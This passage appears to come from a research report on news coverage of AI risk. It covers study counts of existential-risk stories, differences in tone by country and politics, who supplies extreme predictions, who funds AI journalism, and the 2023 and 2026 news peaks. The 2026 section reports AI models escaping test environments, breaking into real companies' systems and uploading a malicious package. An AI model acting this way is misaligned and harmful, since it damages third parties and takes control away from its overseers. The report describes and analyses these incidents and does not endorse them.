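| AI articles that report a harm | 28 | 381 | 7.3% |
| AI stories on the front page | 8 | 40 | 20% |

The front-page numbers are invented, and none of the studies discussed here measured front pages. The example illustrates how people can describe the same newspaper very differently without miscounting. A subscriber who reads every article finds existential risk in one of every 36 AI articles, while someone who sees only the front page each day finds it in one of every five.

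Existential risk's share of AI coverage also depends on readership. Rose gave a ratio of five to one for the readership of the Guardian's pair of articles. If each of the 28 articles in the example had five times as many readers as an ordinary AI article, existential risk would account for nearly 13 per cent of AI article reads. Timing can also raise the share. Attention to AI risk peaked in 2023 and again in 2026, and if half of the 28 articles appeared in a month when the paper ran 100 AI stories, they would make up 14 per cent of that month's AI coverage.

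So a low overall count refutes the claim that catastrophe dominates what journalists write, but not critics' claim that it dominates what people see. To settle the second claim, researchers would need to count front pages, home pages and clicks, which is harder because newspapers usually keep their traffic figures private.

### Negative, cautious and catastrophic

Many studies don't count subjects at all. They measure tone, and it is easy to read a finding about tone as one about doom.

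Vicsek and colleagues found that three leading American dailies covered AI cautiously. Their study, published in 2026, covered 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, dating from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT. Three trained students coded each article by hand. Benefits were more prominent in 46 per cent of the articles and drawbacks in 37 per cent. The most common negative point by far, in 53 per cent, was that AI did not work very well. About a quarter of the articles raised bias or inequality, and a similar number raised power and regulation. Only five mentioned a fear of massive job losses, and only "a few" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

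Caution here means low expectations. The researchers found hype, such as comparisons of AI with electricity or fire, in a small number of articles, often in just a sentence or two. They found disappointment more often. A New York Times article, for example, presented IBM's Watson system as a lesson in technological hubris. Complaints that AI is clumsy are negative, but they count against both extreme stories, because AI would have to work extremely well either to end the world or to perfect it. The Washington Post printed the most hype of the three and also more gloom, including a writer's fear that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Vicsek and colleagues considered such gloom a very minor part of even the Post's coverage.

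These results date from when AI was much less capable. The same newspapers could hardly make its shortcomings their main complaint today, and it would be interesting to know what they criticise most now.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They argue that the three newspapers told a story of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI will certainly change everything but nobody knows how. They reject the idea that journalists simply hyped AI. They call the coverage a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the outcome, and journalists both report the struggle and take part in it. All three papers compared AI to nuclear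 weapons or climate change, so existential fears are part of the drama, but catastrophe is only one possible ending.

This describes how the stories work and doesn't measure how many of them end badly. It does offer an alternative to dividing coverage into catastrophe and utopia, because a single article can contain both hope and fear and leave the matter open. Magalhães still criticises the newspapers. He thinks that presenting AI as inevitable served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who have long called for resistance. On that view, the coverage lacks people who say that society could refuse the technology, and moving the coverage towards the middle of the debate would not help.

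### Differences between countries

The tone of AI news depends a good deal on where it appears. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Its dataset has 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024, with 8,924 about AI and 4,000 for comparison. Piper and Pearman used two language models to state the moral of each article in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. For instance, a story about a company that trained a chatbot on stolen books might have the moral that ambition needs limits.

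Morals from North American articles contained words like "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation" and "greed" more often than those from the other regions, and words like "prosperity", "progress" and "cooperation" less often. After adjusting for differences between models and instructions, North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral.

Piper and Pearman then asked whether North American journalists were especially worried about AI or were negative in general. They compared the AI articles with others from the same news organisations that contained the search terms but were about other things ("AI" can also mean Air India, for example). In North America, the estimated chance that an article was negative was 33.1 per cent if it was about AI and 40.8 per cent if it was not. In the other regions, the chance was 12.8 to 14.7 per cent for AI articles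 and 14.9 to 24.5 per cent for comparison articles. North American AI news was therefore much more negative than AI news elsewhere, but less negative than the other North American articles in the sample. This suggests that the journalists were negative in general, which fits the older research on news values that found a preference for bad news of every kind.

The researchers also offer weaker evidence. When they compared articles of similar sentiment, the 15.1-point gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. But a moral about greed or harm is likely to make an article negative, so adjusting for negativity would shrink the gap whatever its cause. The remaining five points could reflect a specific American or Canadian worry about AI, and a gap remained whichever newspaper the researchers left out.

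Other comparisons point the same way. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* applies Cave and Dihal's scheme of hopes and fears to newspapers in four countries. It reports more dystopian coverage in Britain and the United States and more utopian coverage in China and India. These labels sound more extreme than the coverage they describe. The dystopian stories focused on job losses and misinformation, and the utopian ones on technological leadership, economic growth and social progress. Because obsolescence is one of the fears in the scheme, a newspaper full of articles about redundant workers would count as dystopian even if it never mentioned extinction.

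*The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on how people use generative AI, summarises a large study of headlines around the world. Most of the headlines were neutral, and negative ones outnumbered positive ones. About 24 per cent were negative in the richer countries of the Global North, while outlets in the Global South emphasised innovation more.

The tone of a country's AI coverage is a poor guide to its subject. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, existential risk appeared in 6.7 per cent of the North American articles that reported harm, slightly below the world average. Europe and the Middle East had the highest figure, 9.0 per cent, and Africa the lowest. Yet Piper and Pearman found AI news much less negative in some regions, including the Middle East, than in North America. Because these percentages are shares of articles that reported harm, a region with many articles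 about ordinary harms will have a smaller share about existential ones, which could explain part of the difference.

ChatGPT didn't have the same effect everywhere either. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* compares coverage before and after its launch, and its subtitle describes a shift "from concern to optimism". Ryazanov and colleagues found the reverse on the big English-language sites. One group of Chilean articles did turn darker. These articles covered the uncertainties of generative AI, such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT and a model's predictions of devastating earthquakes, and contained more sadness and anger than those on other topics. Criticism of "the media" for frightening people about AI is mostly criticism of English-speaking media, largely in rich countries.

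### Left and right

Outlets on the left and right cover AI differently, but they don't divide into one side predicting doom and the other utopia. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of right-wing outlets' articles about harm and 6.8 per cent of left-wing outlets'. The researchers used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which also has categories for centre-left, centre-right and least biased outlets. Both left-wing and right-wing outlets reported more of nearly every kind of risk than the least biased ones did. In Oceania, 23.1 per cent of right-wing outlets' articles covered existential risk, but the sample contained very few articles from those outlets.

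In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues looked more closely at the United States, with 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. These are some of the results, again as shares of the articles that reported harm:

| Risk | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
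| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. Their examples included Google's Gemini showing America's founding fathers as people of colour, and chatbots that favoured left-wing news sources. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. On malicious use, right-wing outlets worried that the government would "make AI woke", while left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. Both sides gave misinformation about the same amount of coverage, but they disagreed about who was being misled.

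The most important difference for the polarisation claim is in how outlets covered the safety of AI systems. Left-wing outlets wrote about systems that were not good enough, such as a chatbot with crude safeguards, while right-wing outlets concentrated on systems that might be too powerful, and on extinction or the loss of control over civilisation. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this difference but no counts, so it's hard to say how strong it is. Right-wing outlets also supplied only about 6 per cent of the American articles, or some 460, so a few prolific websites could have a large effect on the results for that group.

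This seems to conflict with the results of Vicsek and colleagues. Half of the Washington Post's articles gave more weight to costs than to benefits, compared with 43 per cent at the New York Times and only 27 per cent at the Wall Street Journal, the most right-leaning of the three. But the Journal is a paywalled business newspaper, and Allaham and colleagues could include only free articles. A free right-wing website and a financial daily may have little in common besides being conservative. The Journal also ran several articles that attacked AI hype, so its favourable coverage wasn't credulous.

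Older British research also found that right-leaning outlets wrote more about the economy and national security, while left-leaning ones wrote more about discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins examined British headlines in 2023 and found no strong divide between outlets.

The best source on changes over time is *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. Paluch used software that scores the emotional tone of words to analyse 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, and fixed the hypotheses and statistical methods in advance. Tone became slightly more negative between 2018 and 2024, at about the same rate in left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Language about the future, however, became more positive, mostly because of centrist outlets. If the press had been splitting along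 party lines, the trends in left-wing and right-wing outlets should have diverged more clearly.

### Which articles the studies include

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the articles they chose.

| Study | Period | Which articles count |
|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 – June 2022 | AI in the title or first paragraph, three elite US dailies |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 – May 2023 | Any mention of AI, 18 popular free websites |
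| Allaham and colleagues (27 countries) | Jan 2022 – Oct 2024 | Any of 41 AI keywords, free national outlets |
| Piper and Pearman | Jan 2022 – Sept 2024 | AI among the article's three main topics, 12 large outlets |
| Paluch | Jan 2018 – Dec 2024 | The exact phrase "artificial intelligence", 14 US outlets |

A wide search finds many articles that mention AI only incidentally, such as a profile of a company that uses it, and these lower the measured share of every other kind of coverage. Piper and Pearman first found 48,201 articles, then dropped more than four fifths of them because AI was not a main topic. Paluch's rule may be too narrow, since it would miss an article from 2024 that says only "ChatGPT" or "generative AI".

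Elite newspapers dominate one group of studies and are nearly absent from another. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded subscription sites because they wanted to know what the general public reads. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they identified for the 27-country study, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. If the New York Times covers existential risk more than free websites do, the 2.8 per cent figure is too low. None of the five studies covers television, podcasts or videos, where an hour-long interview with a worried scientist may reach more people than any newspaper article.

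The most serious limitation is that no sample extends past 2024, even in papers from 2026. The samples cover at least part of the first wave of attention to AI risk, in 2023, but miss the second. Warnings about AI are more newsworthy when a system has done something alarming that week, so the share of existential-risk stories could easily be higher in 2026 than it was in 2022–24. Quoting the older percentage as a fact about the press today would be a mistake.

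### One peak or two?

To show that coverage clusters at two poles, researchers would have to place each article on a scale from catastrophe to utopia and find more articles near the ends than in the middle. None of these studies did that, but Vicsek and colleagues came closest, with a scale from benefits to costs. They found that 18 per cent of the articles mentioned only benefits, 27 per cent mostly benefits, 22 per cent mostly costs and 15 per cent only costs. In the remaining 17 per cent, neither dominated. The slight dip in the middle could be read as separating two low peaks. But about half of the articles leaned one way while still mentioning the other side, and the typical cost was a product that didn't work properly.

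The best evidence that coverage has become more polarised comes from a 2025 study by Jain and Ranganathan, which Paluch cites. In specialist technology media, both positive and negative sentiment increased after 2022, as regulation and investment became more prominent. Polarisation would produce this pattern, but so would more articles about record investments and lawsuits, with no rise in predictions of paradise or extinction.

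Paluch's results look more like a slow drift, although averages can hide a split. Most of the headlines studied in *The guarded engagement loop* were neutral, which makes such a split unlikely. Pictures give a similar impression. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from AI articles in six German print publications from 2019 and 2022/23. The dominant figures were people, although critics often complain that such articles are illustrated with sinister robots.

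Up to 2024, AI coverage most likely centred on products, money and present harms. In the big English-language outlets, it shifted towards worry after ChatGPT. Catastrophe made up a small share of coverage, somewhat larger on the political right. Utopia probably made up a small share too, but its size is largely a guess, because the only study here that separated grandiose promises from ordinary good news had just 208 articles, all from before ChatGPT.

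According to Vicsek and colleagues, experts interviewed for the 2022 study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* felt that the public rarely heard stories about "narrow AI", meaning systems built for one task, and wanted more of them to counter fantasies of superintelligence. But in the same period, nine out of ten articles in the three American dailies focused on present-day AI, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared.

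## Who supplies the extreme predictions?

Newsrooms may only be passing on extreme predictions from their sources. If so, critics who blame newsrooms for polarising the debate are blaming the wrong people, and changing how editors choose stories would do less good than they hope. Reporters rely heavily on AI companies, and before ChatGPT the business sources in the news were mostly optimistic. Since then, several company leaders have also warned of catastrophe, and donors who fear AI have paid for journalism about it. But it is hard to tell how much of the extremity comes from sources and how much from newsrooms, because the main studies of sourcing did not compare what sources told reporters with what newspapers printed.

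### Who gets quoted

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' announcements, initiatives and new products, including running shoes and sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, and most of those were chief executives or other senior managers. Universities supplied about half as many sources as industry, and government about a sixth as many.

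Elon Musk alone appeared in 12 per cent of the articles. By then he had publicly called AI a threat to humanity and was also promising self-driving cars, so he could give reporters material for stories about both the dangers and the benefits of AI.

A professor quoted in the news about AI may have ties to the industry. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) counted how often 114 news outlets mentioned the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16 per cent with industry ties received 64.8 per cent of the mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the academic citations, so their standing among other researchers doesn't explain their share of the coverage.

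British technology journalists gave the researchers several reasons. One estimated that at least one email mentioning AI arrived every day. Some regularly wrote stories from press releases, though others strongly denied doing so. Reporters on a deadline also tend to go back to someone who, as one put it, "has got a plausible manner and speaks well". Some admitted to reusing quotes from other outlets' articles, so one appearance in the news can lead to several more. But some of these scholars may have been in the news before they had ties to industry, since technology companies were hiring well-known academics at the time. Those ties may therefore not explain their prominence.

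*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examines what each kind of speaker said about AI in eight newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022. The newspapers were a quality paper and a tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Trained coders found at least one interpretation of AI, such as the idea that it will boost the economy, in 1,588 articles, and noted who put it forward. The researchers also used software to count the people and organisations that appeared as the subject of a sentence.

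| Speaker | Share by hand coding | Share by software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Experts from outside science | 6.3% | Almost none |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The hand coding is more reliable than the software, which counted ministers whom articles merely mentioned and missed most reporters, because they seldom name themselves in their own articles. If we leave out journalists, business accounts for about 36 per cent of the hand-coded interpretations and scientists for about 31 per cent.

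Zai and colleagues had one category for extreme views, which included both euphoric views of AI as a cure for everything or the start of a new age and apocalyptic views of it as a power that might overrule humans or even cause their extinction. Businesspeople and politicians were the most euphoric. Citizens, interest groups and experts from outside science tended towards apocalyptic views. Scientists seem to have been euphoric more often than apocalyptic, for instance about AI's help in working out the structure of proteins, but they also often pointed out its limits.

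So the two extremes came partly from different people, and industry mostly supplied the optimistic one. But the sample ends about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't show whether businesspeople became more pessimistic afterwards.

In the hand coding, journalists put forward most of the interpretations themselves, which seems to suggest that newsrooms do more than pass on other people's views. However, the coders record a reporter as the speaker even if she is rewriting a press release in her own words, so the person who states an interpretation may not be the one who thought of it.

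### Hype from uncritical reporting

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen worked on both British sourcing studies. In an essay for the Reuters Institute, which he then directed, he argues that AI coverage builds hype because reporters depend on industry and often take at face value its claims about what AI can do or might one day do. He cites Canadian research with similar results, which found that Canadian news organisations covered AI more as business than as science and that "very few critical voices" appeared in established media.

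Nielsen reports that many computer scientists complain in private that media coverage of AI is relentlessly negative and focuses too much on killer robots. He accepts that such articles exist, but points to the older studies that found mostly favourable coverage.

Nielsen is mainly concerned with inflated promises, but his explanation works just as well for inflated threats. A reporter who prints a chief executive's claim that AI will cure cancer, without asking how, may do the same when the executive says that AI could kill everyone. Jones (2026) makes this complaint about the autumn of 2026 in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans, and other insiders then offered 10, 20 or 30 per cent. Jones says journalists repeated these round numbers and seldom asked for evidence. Jones wrote the piece for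 Pull The Plug, a group that campaigns against AI's harms, and does not say how many interviews there were.

### Does catastrophe talk serve AI companies?

Some critics go further and say that the industry created the catastrophe story. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story imposed by AI companies. The critics differ on what the companies gain from it.

One motive for extreme predictions is sales. In 2023 Sam Altman described the move to a world with superintelligence as perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in history. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says of such language, "The paranoia is the marketing." Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) develops the argument that doomsaying sells AI by implying that a technology that could destroy everyone must be immensely powerful and therefore deserve immense investment.

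Another is favourable regulation. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, told Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that AI companies were attempting regulatory capture, which means getting rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Big companies might welcome a costly licensing system, for example, if smaller competitors could not afford it. Gebru would prefer to hold companies liable under existing laws.

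The third is distraction. Hanna and Bender made an early version of this argument in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. Lennard (2026) revived it in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* on 14 September 2026, after Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk had joined calls to slow AI development. Lennard doesn't claim to know whether they meant it, but she argues that, either way, talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for drawing attention away from the harms that AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious, because Americans of different political views were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She also objects to presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption, because either story makes a polluting data centre look trivial.

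Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, combines all three. He argues that doomsday talk helps companies exaggerate what their software can do, prepares the way for laws that protect them, and draws attention away from less fantastical problems, such as regulators that no longer function. He adds that it puts some distance between executives and their own bad decisions, because if software has escaped human control, nobody needs to ask who released it. But Bode also blames news organisations, which he says can chase clicks with such stories "without actually challenging wealth and power".

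### Replies to the argument

Many of the people who warn about AI have no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made their names as university scientists. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants companies to stop building more powerful systems, which would leave them with no new ones to sell. These people may still have a book, a charity or a reputation to promote, but that is a much weaker motive than the one the critics describe.

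Some of them gave up good jobs. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 out of fear that AI would wipe out humanity. Bode objects that Coxon had been at the company for only four months and had already made a lot of money.

The warnings are also much older than the products. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Yudkowsky was writing about the danger long before companies sold chatbots. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. The simpler explanation is that he believed it, though a critic could say that he was preparing the market.

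These replies work well against the idea that companies invented the story to sell products, but not against Lennard's argument, because a sincere warning can still be convenient. A weakness in her argument is that whether a warning is a distraction depends mainly on whether the danger is real. If it is, talking about it is no more a distraction than talking about data centres, even if some billionaires benefit. People who disagree about the danger will therefore probably keep disagreeing about whether the warnings are a distraction.

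The critics' argument also makes predictions about money and news coverage, and the evidence on these is mixed:

- **Investment.** If doom sells, warnings should attract investors. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. A few days of share prices prove little, though, and Jacobin points out that years of such talk have not hurt business.
- **Other companies.** If doom served the whole industry, most of its leaders should spread it. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen, who have a great deal to gain from AI, dismiss it. At most it serves some companies, perhaps those that want to look more responsible than their competitors.
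- **Crowding out.** If doom distracts the press, present harms should get little coverage. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, they got far more than existential risk did. They might have had even more without it, and those articles end in 2024.

### Who pays for AI journalism?

Conservative outlets in the United States instead attribute the catastrophe story to wealthy donors who fear AI. They point to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that runs a fellowship for reporters. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows get three months of training and then work at a news organisation for nine months. Past hosts include CBS News, MIT Technology Review and TIME.

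Nobody disputes that most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave 89 per cent of it, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has warned about AI for years, gave 8 per cent.

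Tarbell is now spending more, and in October 2026 it promised $10 million for AI journalism by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". The money can pay for new reporting teams, among other things (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Kevin Roose, the journalist whom Bing's chatbot told to leave his wife, is one of the podcast's two presenters.

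The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accuses Tarbell's donors of paying to put reporters in newsrooms where they amplify the donors' concerns. The newspaper reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy". Tarbell also says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, regardless of their ideology.

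The Examiner's review is weak evidence of influence because it didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write a lot about safety and regulation. The topics the newspaper lists don't suggest a campaign about extinction. They include deepfakes, cheating, bigotry, data centres' energy use and chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders. These are mostly the present harms that Lennard and Bode want reporters to cover. One item, about models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is closer to the donors' main worry.

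Tarbell's rules also can't rule out subtler effects. A donor can influence coverage without editing anything if the money pays for reporters who already think AI safety is important. Transformer, Tarbell's own publication, states in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that its funders have no editorial control, but also that it has some "core views", beyond which it welcomes debate.

A newspaper that keeps full control of a story can still owe its readers disclosure of who pays the reporter. When a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC disclosed that the institute helps to fund Tarbell. In *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, published by Fox News, Briceno (2026) complained that TIME, The Verge and others had not told readers about such ties.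 He also pointed out that one of Tarbell's backers is an investor in Anthropic, which raises a commercial conflict of interest as well as an ideological one.

Six weeks later, Bolt (2026) made a similar complaint in *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover*. He accused TIME of publishing an alarmist cover about AI in September without telling readers about funding ties to the movement behind the alarm. TIME has hosted Tarbell fellows, but that doesn't show that a donor was involved in the cover. TIME does not appear to have replied publicly.

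TIME also has close relations with the companies it covers. In a memo to staff on 31 August, TIME (2026) announced more AI coverage and a forum for AI leaders in Washington. It also praised its recent cover story on OpenAI, for which the company had given it "unprecedented access". A critic who worries that a fellowship could make the magazine too friendly to people who fear AI should also worry that access and conferences could bias it towards people who build AI, though there is no evidence of either effect at TIME.

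### Money for campaigns

Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the broader accusation that the fear of extinction is the product of an organised, well-funded campaign by effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and their allies. Grants like Tarbell's confirm that there is money, but it is much harder to show that the money produced the fear. Donors to such groups would say that they pay for warnings because they think the danger is real, as donors to cancer charities do.

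People who want faster development spend money too. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Its leaders say they want one national policy in place of conflicting state laws. This spending is hard to compare with Tarbell's, since a political fund buys advertisements and doesn't pay reporters' salaries. The industry's nearest equivalent to Tarbell may be the public relations departments that send journalists AI stories every day.

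### Telling supply from selection

Two events from September 2026 show how the balance between supply and editors' choices can vary. In one, the heads of three AI companies said that AI development should slow down. Almost any newspaper would report powerful people saying something surprising about their own business, even if its editors had no preference for alarming stories, so supply explains most of that coverage. Editors' choices mattered more when Coxon resigned, because employees often leave AI companies and editors made this resignation a major story. Even so, Bode says that a series of hacks by AI agents had prompted Coxon's warning, which gave editors a better reason to take it seriously than the frightening quote alone.

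The predictions experts offer and the ones journalists choose to quote also affect each other. Journalists may call back an expert who gives a percentage more often than one who answers "it depends". After a few years, the available experts will include many who talk in percentages, and a newspaper that quotes them will seem only to be passing on what they say. Newsrooms might therefore share the blame for extreme predictions even if the quotes in the news matched what sources offered.

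To separate the two, researchers could collect everything that sources offered reporters in one month, including press releases and full interview transcripts, and compare it with the quotes that appeared. If the experts were mostly moderate in the transcripts and extreme in print, selection would be the main cause. The 2019 study by Brennen and colleagues comes closest, because it started with two lists of leading academics and included those whom reporters ignored. It didn't record what anyone predicted, so it can't show that reporters preferred those who made extreme predictions. But it does show that reporters had other people to call, since 176 of the 300 academics on the lists had no mentions.

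## How was AI risk reported when it led the news in 2023 and 2026?

AI risk led the news for a few weeks in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026. Both times, the most prominent stories were warnings of catastrophe, and utopian promises were less prominent, so the coverage leaned towards one extreme instead of splitting between two. In 2026 journalists could report actual incidents as well as predictions, because AI systems had just broken into real companies' computers.

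### Three warnings in the spring of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules. They said other AI development could continue. The New York Times headlined its report "Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I., Citing 'Profound Risks to Society'". Musk was the most famous of more than a thousand signatories, who included leading AI researchers.

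Some of the sharpest objections to the letter came from people who were no more optimistic about AI than its supporters. In the same week, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME that a pause was not enough and that the world should shut such projects down. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers.

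On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google under the headline "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". Hinton complained on Twitter the same day that the article implied he had left in order to criticise Google. He said he had left to speak freely about AI, and that Google had acted very responsibly. The main news was accurate, but the implication Hinton objected to is a small example of a conflict frame, because it presents a worry about a technology as a quarrel with an employer.

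The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published its 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May. The single sentence ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gave no probability, date or explanation of how AI might cause extinction, so headline writers had no such details to include. The BBC's headline was "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", and the New York Times used "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn".

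Newspapers soon printed replies. Two days after the statement, Silicon Republic published *Why claiming AI will cause human extinction is a bit of a stretch* (2023), featuring the Irish computer scientist Barry O'Sullivan. The Irish Examiner's *Another warning about the AI apocalypse?*, from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, was a fairly moderate column that an editor presented as one side of a fight. The headline continued with "I don't buy it", but according to the summary below it, AI carried "sobering risks", would also bring huge advances, and needed global rules.

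Readers had to look outside the newspapers for a utopian reply, such as Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Ordinary good news about AI was also scarce in the headlines. According to Freethink, only 13 per cent of the British headlines that Roe and Perkins studied from early 2023 concerned positive uses of AI.

### From the break-ins to the calls for a slowdown

The second episode began in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About a week later, Anthropic said its models had also got into real systems during tests. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report published by Fortune.

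Anthropic later described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

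At the end of July, employees of AI companies published an open letter to the US government, and three news organisations described its request differently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wrote that the employees wanted support for tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. AFP's report, which appeared in The Straits Times as *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), called the letter a request for a coordinated slowdown. CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, described a demand for regulation "to rein in Big Tech". Lichtenberg's description sounds like a technical proposal and CNN's like a revolt against employers, although AFP reported that one of those employers, Dario Amodei, had signed. The reported number of signatories also ranged from more than 1,000 to nearly 1,400, perhaps because people kept signing.

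OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and international coordination. A day or two later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He explained his decision in seven posts on X, from an account with fewer than a hundred followers, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal profile. Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct.

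Amodei did not defend his company against the accusation. He said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*), but he also published a plan to keep building. Sam Altman had already suggested in July that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development", and by mid-September he and Musk had joined Amodei in calling for a slowdown.

Opponents of a slowdown soon responded with criticism. Jensen Huang of Nvidia admired Coxon's courage but called talk of "armageddon" irresponsible. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) alleged that an organised movement had planned the whole affair. People in the AI safety movement did spread Coxon's posts within minutes, and one of them had encouraged him to resign. But friends in most causes help each other in this way, and such help would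 not explain why so many strangers paid attention.

Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. President Trump said a capable president was a sufficient guardrail, and China dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. The White House was already preparing a voluntary framework for reviewing some models before release, but Gold and colleagues noted that the administration would not publish the details.

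### What Coxon said and what headline writers kept

In the posts that NDTV reproduced at length, Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability of extinction. He also wrote that some executives who sound sensible in the press are afraid in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

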